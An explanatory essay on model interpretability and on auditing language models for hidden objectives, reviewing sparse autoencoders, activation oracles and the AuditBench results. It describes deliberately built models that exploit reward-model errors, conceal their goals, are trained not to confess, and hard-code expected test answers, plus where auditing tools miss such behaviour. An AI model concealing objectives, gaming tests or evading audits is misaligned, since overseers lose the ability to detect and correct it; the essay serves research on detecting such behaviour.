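The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use models that are transparent by construction. She reasons that a post hoc explanation cannot match its model everywhere, since a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. She also shows nearly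 identical saliency maps for the labels "husky" and "flute" on the same photograph. The maps show which parts of the photograph influenced the network's output, but not why it would choose one label over the other.

She denies that transparent models are generally less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate. She suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are.

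Zech's network had picked up the word "portable" on some X-rays, and Rudin writes that with an interpretable or even an explainable model "this issue would never have gone unnoticed". Zech's study only partly supports this. Its maps revealed the metal tokens, but the researchers found the text and the reversed colours by looking at the images.

Rudin's case is most convincing for data such as age or number of arrests, where each feature means something to the reader, as a single pixel does not. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, and proposes networks that classify them by comparing cases. Such a network could show that a corner of one X-ray affected the result because it resembled a corner of another. This would accurately describe the calculation, unlike a saliency map that highlights a tag the network did not use. A radiologist would recognise a shared marker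 as irrelevant, but might see nothing wrong if the two corners matched only because the images had been compressed in the same way.

### Krishnan's case for other means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), questions whether opacity is the real problem. Like Lipton, she finds the word "interpretability" imprecise, and she argues that people usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. In her view, interpretability is only one possible way to achieve these purposes, and treating it as the goal draws attention away from the others.

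Much of the X-ray evidence supports her. A hospital wants correct diagnoses for its own patients, and nobody had to interpret the networks to find out that they would not provide them, because testing at another site showed this. The most effective remedy in Zech's study, making the pneumonia rate the same in the images from both hospitals, did not need interpretation either. It almost eliminated the gap between the held-out score and the Indiana score, although the held-out score was also much lower, at 0.739. Even the marker swap only compared a network's outputs for two versions of an image.

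But DeGrave and colleagues chose what to swap by looking at saliency maps, which highlighted the shoulders as well as the markers. Without such a lead, a tester has to guess which of many possible edits to try. Another outside test of the usual kind would not reveal a shortcut common to all hospitals, such as the chest drain. To detect it, someone has to suspect the drain and collect images of untreated patients.

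Outside tests also need enough patients with the disease. Indiana's 3,807 images included only 39 with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A small hospital that tested a classifier on its own patients before buying it could easily miss a serious loss of accuracy.

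## Audits of language models with planted objectives

Adebayo and colleagues could tell whether an explanation had exposed a faulty network because they had planted the fault themselves. Researchers use the same method to look for hidden objectives in language models. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. Nobody has a list of a commercial chat assistant's true objectives, so if an auditor reports that the assistant secretly promotes one company's products, nobody can check whether the report is right. Researchers therefore train a model to have an objective they have chosen, give it to auditors who don't know the objective, and count how often the auditors find it. The researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

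### A contest between human teams

Much of this work builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and others. Developers often train chat assistants with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant can raise its score by exploiting them. Marks and others trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting such mistakes, then trained it to conceal this objective.

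Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams found it by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a model's internal states, but this was only one of several techniques in the contest. In another, which needed no access to the model's internals, the auditors had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to hide something in its replies may still reveal it in other text.

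Three successes out of four show that people can find a planted objective, but not how much each technique contributed. A contest between people is also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. Bricken and others later gave the same model to language-model agents, which could also uncover the objective. Agents can repeat an investigation hundreds of times with different tools, so researchers can measure how much each tool helps.

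### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents each token by a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list seldom has a meaning that people can identify. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and they hope each feature will have such a meaning.

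Researchers first run the model on a large amount of ordinary text and record its activations $h$ at one layer. An encoder $E$ turns each activation into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths and sets all but the strongest few to zero. A decoder $D$ contains one direction for each feature and adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts both parts so that the sum $\hat h$ comes close to the original activation:

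$$z = \text{TopK}\big(E(h)\big), \qquad \hat h = Dz, \qquad \text{minimise}\;\; \frac{\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (1.6, 1.2, 0.1), and the dictionary contains a feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). At a strength of 2, that feature alone gives (1.6, 1.2, 0), which matches the activation almost exactly.

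The features have no names at this stage. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) treat such a description as a hypothesis and test it on new examples. They also subtract the feature's contribution from the activation, or add more of it, while the model runs to see whether the model's behaviour changes. An auditor can then prompt a suspect model and read the labels of the active features.

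A sparse autoencoder also has a gap between its training objective and its purpose. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, but auditors want features they can understand. The loss does not measure whether a feature has a clear meaning or whether the autoencoder has learned the feature an auditor needs.

Finding that feature is also hard when the dictionary is large, and Wu and Che's has 65,536 features. To narrow the search, they trained one dictionary on four models together, fitted it to a fifth model, and trained a second dictionary on what the first could not reconstruct. They tested this on two models in which they had planted odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or defending Ptolemy's astronomy. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in the second dictionary in all six runs. Such a feature did not rank first in an ordinary sparse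 autoencoder, which they tried on one of the two models.

These objectives suited the method because none of the four reference models shared them. A fault common to all the models, such as a tendency to flatter users, would probably appear in the shared dictionary, where nothing would mark it as unusual.

### AuditBench and its automated investigator

AuditBench compares internal and external tools on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only when particular subjects come up. For example, some models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others are sceptical about laws to regulate AI.

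They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. The combinations gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the overall success rates:

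| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, from many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the first words of replies, for many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

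The three best tools were all external. In each, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and the investigator read the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because it seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

Much of the external tools' success came from making a model reproduce its training data. With text completion, the investigator found the planted behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because these models tended to write more documents of the same kind. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When made to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then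 compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it was planted. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find this behaviour.

On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases, such as scepticism about AI regulation. In one model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs by chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned regulation and criticism of government. With each of two external tools, however, the investigator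 found it in 15.

A tool can also give the right evidence to an investigator that doesn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator failed to recognise what the evidence meant, unlike the doctors who explained the asthma rule. A more capable investigator might get more from the same features.

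### Questioning a model trained to admit mistakes

An auditor can also retrain a model so that it answers questions about itself more honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model gave a right or wrong answer to a factual question, then truthfully said whether the answer was correct. The exchanges contained nothing about hidden objectives.

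The researchers next gave the model long tasks with a secret instruction. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors, choose only American Airlines even though those flights cost far more, and keep this confidential. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The retrained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Li and colleagues summarise these results with the F1 score, which combines the share of admissions that are true and the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. The score rose from 0 for the original model to 0.98 for the retrained one.

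This is a strong result for objectives given in a model's instructions. It may not hold for objectives acquired in training, because the model has no text to repeat and may be unable to describe what it has learned. The confessions also concerned what the instructions said, whether or not the model had followed them.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use a second language model to answer questions about the activations of the model being audited. This second model, called an activation oracle, receives the activations as part of its input and answers in ordinary language. An auditor can ask, for example, what secret word the audited model is hiding, without needing a dictionary of features.

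The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine, or of the version from which that model was fine-tuned. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At an early layer, the program adds an activation $v_i$ from the suspect model to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. The oracles learned to identify the instructions a model had received, to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive, and to reconstruct the words just before or after the activations. The training included no models with planted secrets.

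The main tests used models with hidden information or instructions. In the word game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word but must never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. On models that secretly follow a coded instruction in the prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal tool 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best external method on two of the three kinds of secret.

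In another test, the researchers had trained models to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. An agent using the oracle typically identified the subject of the training but not that the advice was bad. An earlier internal method had the same limitation. In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the best internal tools on the easiest models. They helped the investigator find the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

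An oracle's answer is a post hoc explanation of the kind Lipton and Rudin discuss, and like other such explanations it can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles are often wrong and give an answer even when there is little evidence for one. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret word needs some other way to tell the 21% of answers that are right from the 79% that are wrong.

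### The traces of narrow training

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted objectives may be unusually easy to identify. Researchers usually plant one by fine-tuning an already trained model on a narrow set of examples, whereas a real assistant's training covers thousands of subjects.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 33 fine-tuned models and the originals on 10,000 passages of random web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations:

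$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position in the passage $x$, and $N$ is the number of passages. This difference was enough to reveal the subject of the training. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers amplified the difference, added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write baking instructions. An agent with access to such evidence identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, even with ten times as many questions.

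Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its loss by favouring cake-related text whatever the input. When they tested this by removing the difference from the activations, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. Models trained broadly as chat assistants showed little or no such trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also removed most of the trace, though it sometimes weakened the planted belief.

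Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the method used to plant a behaviour in a model affects how easily tools can find it. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they trained several versions by different methods and adjusted the training until nearly all of them showed the quirk about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mainly from the training method.

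Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that the researchers had trained directly, and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers built the quirk into an ordinary stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards. Building it in during training is probably the closest of their methods to how a real fault would arise.

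The effect of mixing in unrelated data varied, whereas Minder and colleagues had found a consistent one. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to find twice and easier twice, and made little difference in four. No single adjustment therefore makes a planted quirk realistic. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones, but a tool's score on one model with a planted quirk depends partly on how that model was made.

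### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) later used faults that nobody had planted to test tools that examine a model's internals. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they had an agent search language models' responses for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause.

For example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain some code that included this function:

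`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

Gemma wrongly described the possible results of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, rather than 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

Each such experiment shows whether a particular edit changes the behaviour. The researchers asked a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict these results. It always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool that describes activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies, and after another model had spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool. A weak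 investigator is therefore not the whole explanation for the tool-to-agent gap.

The researchers suggest that the tools work better on planted secrets because an auditor can look for a concept that is active but never mentioned in the conversation, as in the Taboo game. Gemma's mistake, however, came from words already in the prompt. The tools usually showed both the input names and the description of the range, but almost never that one had caused the other. The tool that describes activations in words produced an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

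This is good evidence against assuming that success on planted models carries over to ordinary faults, but weaker evidence about hidden objectives. An objective would affect many conversations and might leave a more constant trace than misreading a function, which is a response to one prompt. The test also used only behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain, so an auditor with access to the model could run the edit and would not need an internal tool.

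### Why researchers still plant objectives

If planted objectives are easy to detect, a tool's failures are more informative than its successes. The ordinary sparse autoencoders in AuditBench added little even on the easiest models, so there is little reason to expect them to help more on harder ones. Researchers could measure how little they added only because the objectives were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues both conclude that each tool should be tested on models made in many different ways.

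Planting an objective can also make it harder to find, at least with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations directly into words. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. When they re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, the quirk was easier to find in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

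Wang and colleagues then planted biases that a medical model might pick up from real data, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. They audited 163 versions. An internal tool detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. Realism therefore has no single effect on how easy a model is to audit, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

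A model's written reasoning was a more consistent external sign. Auditors without internal tools did better when it mentioned the patient's race, sex or age as a reason for the answer. But the researchers had trained these models only to choose biased answers, not to hide their reasons.

Wang and colleagues propose scoring each planted model for realism by measuring how closely its knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations resemble those of the original model. They acknowledge that these scores are proxies and that Goodhart's law may apply to them. A developer could raise every score and still produce a model unlike any that would arise naturally.

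### What a clean audit can establish

If a tool's results suggest that a model favours one country, an auditor can test this by asking the same policy question about several countries and comparing the answers. Wu and Che ran a similar test on Qwen-2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in which they had planted nothing. Their second dictionary contained a group of features for justifying emergency powers and media restrictions. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the share of answers that stressed law and order, but did not change the answers to 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che present the finding as a difference between Qwen and four other models on the prompts they used, which is narrower than a claim about Qwen's objectives.

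Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and that audits never accuse the other 900 wrongly. On the hardest AuditBench models, the average success rate across tools was about 22%. Audits with this success rate would find 22 of the 100 and clear 978 models, of which 78 would still have a hidden objective. The chance that a cleared model has one is then

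$$\frac{78}{978} \approx 8\%,$$

compared with 10% before the audit. With the best tool on the easiest models, which succeeded in about 87% of runs, the chance would fall to about 1.4%. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which of the two success rates applies.

The assumption about false accusations is also generous. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, the investigator knew there was something to find, and it could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. An auditor of a real model would have to check all ten guesses and might find that none was right. Li and colleagues, by contrast, included models with no hidden objective, so they could report a rate of false confessions.

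Even a perfect audit describes the model only at the time of the audit. If a developer keeps training an assistant on users' ratings, it may later learn to flatter them. The audit also doesn't cover how people use the model. The pneumonia network had no hidden objective, but the way doctors would have used it put asthma patients in danger.
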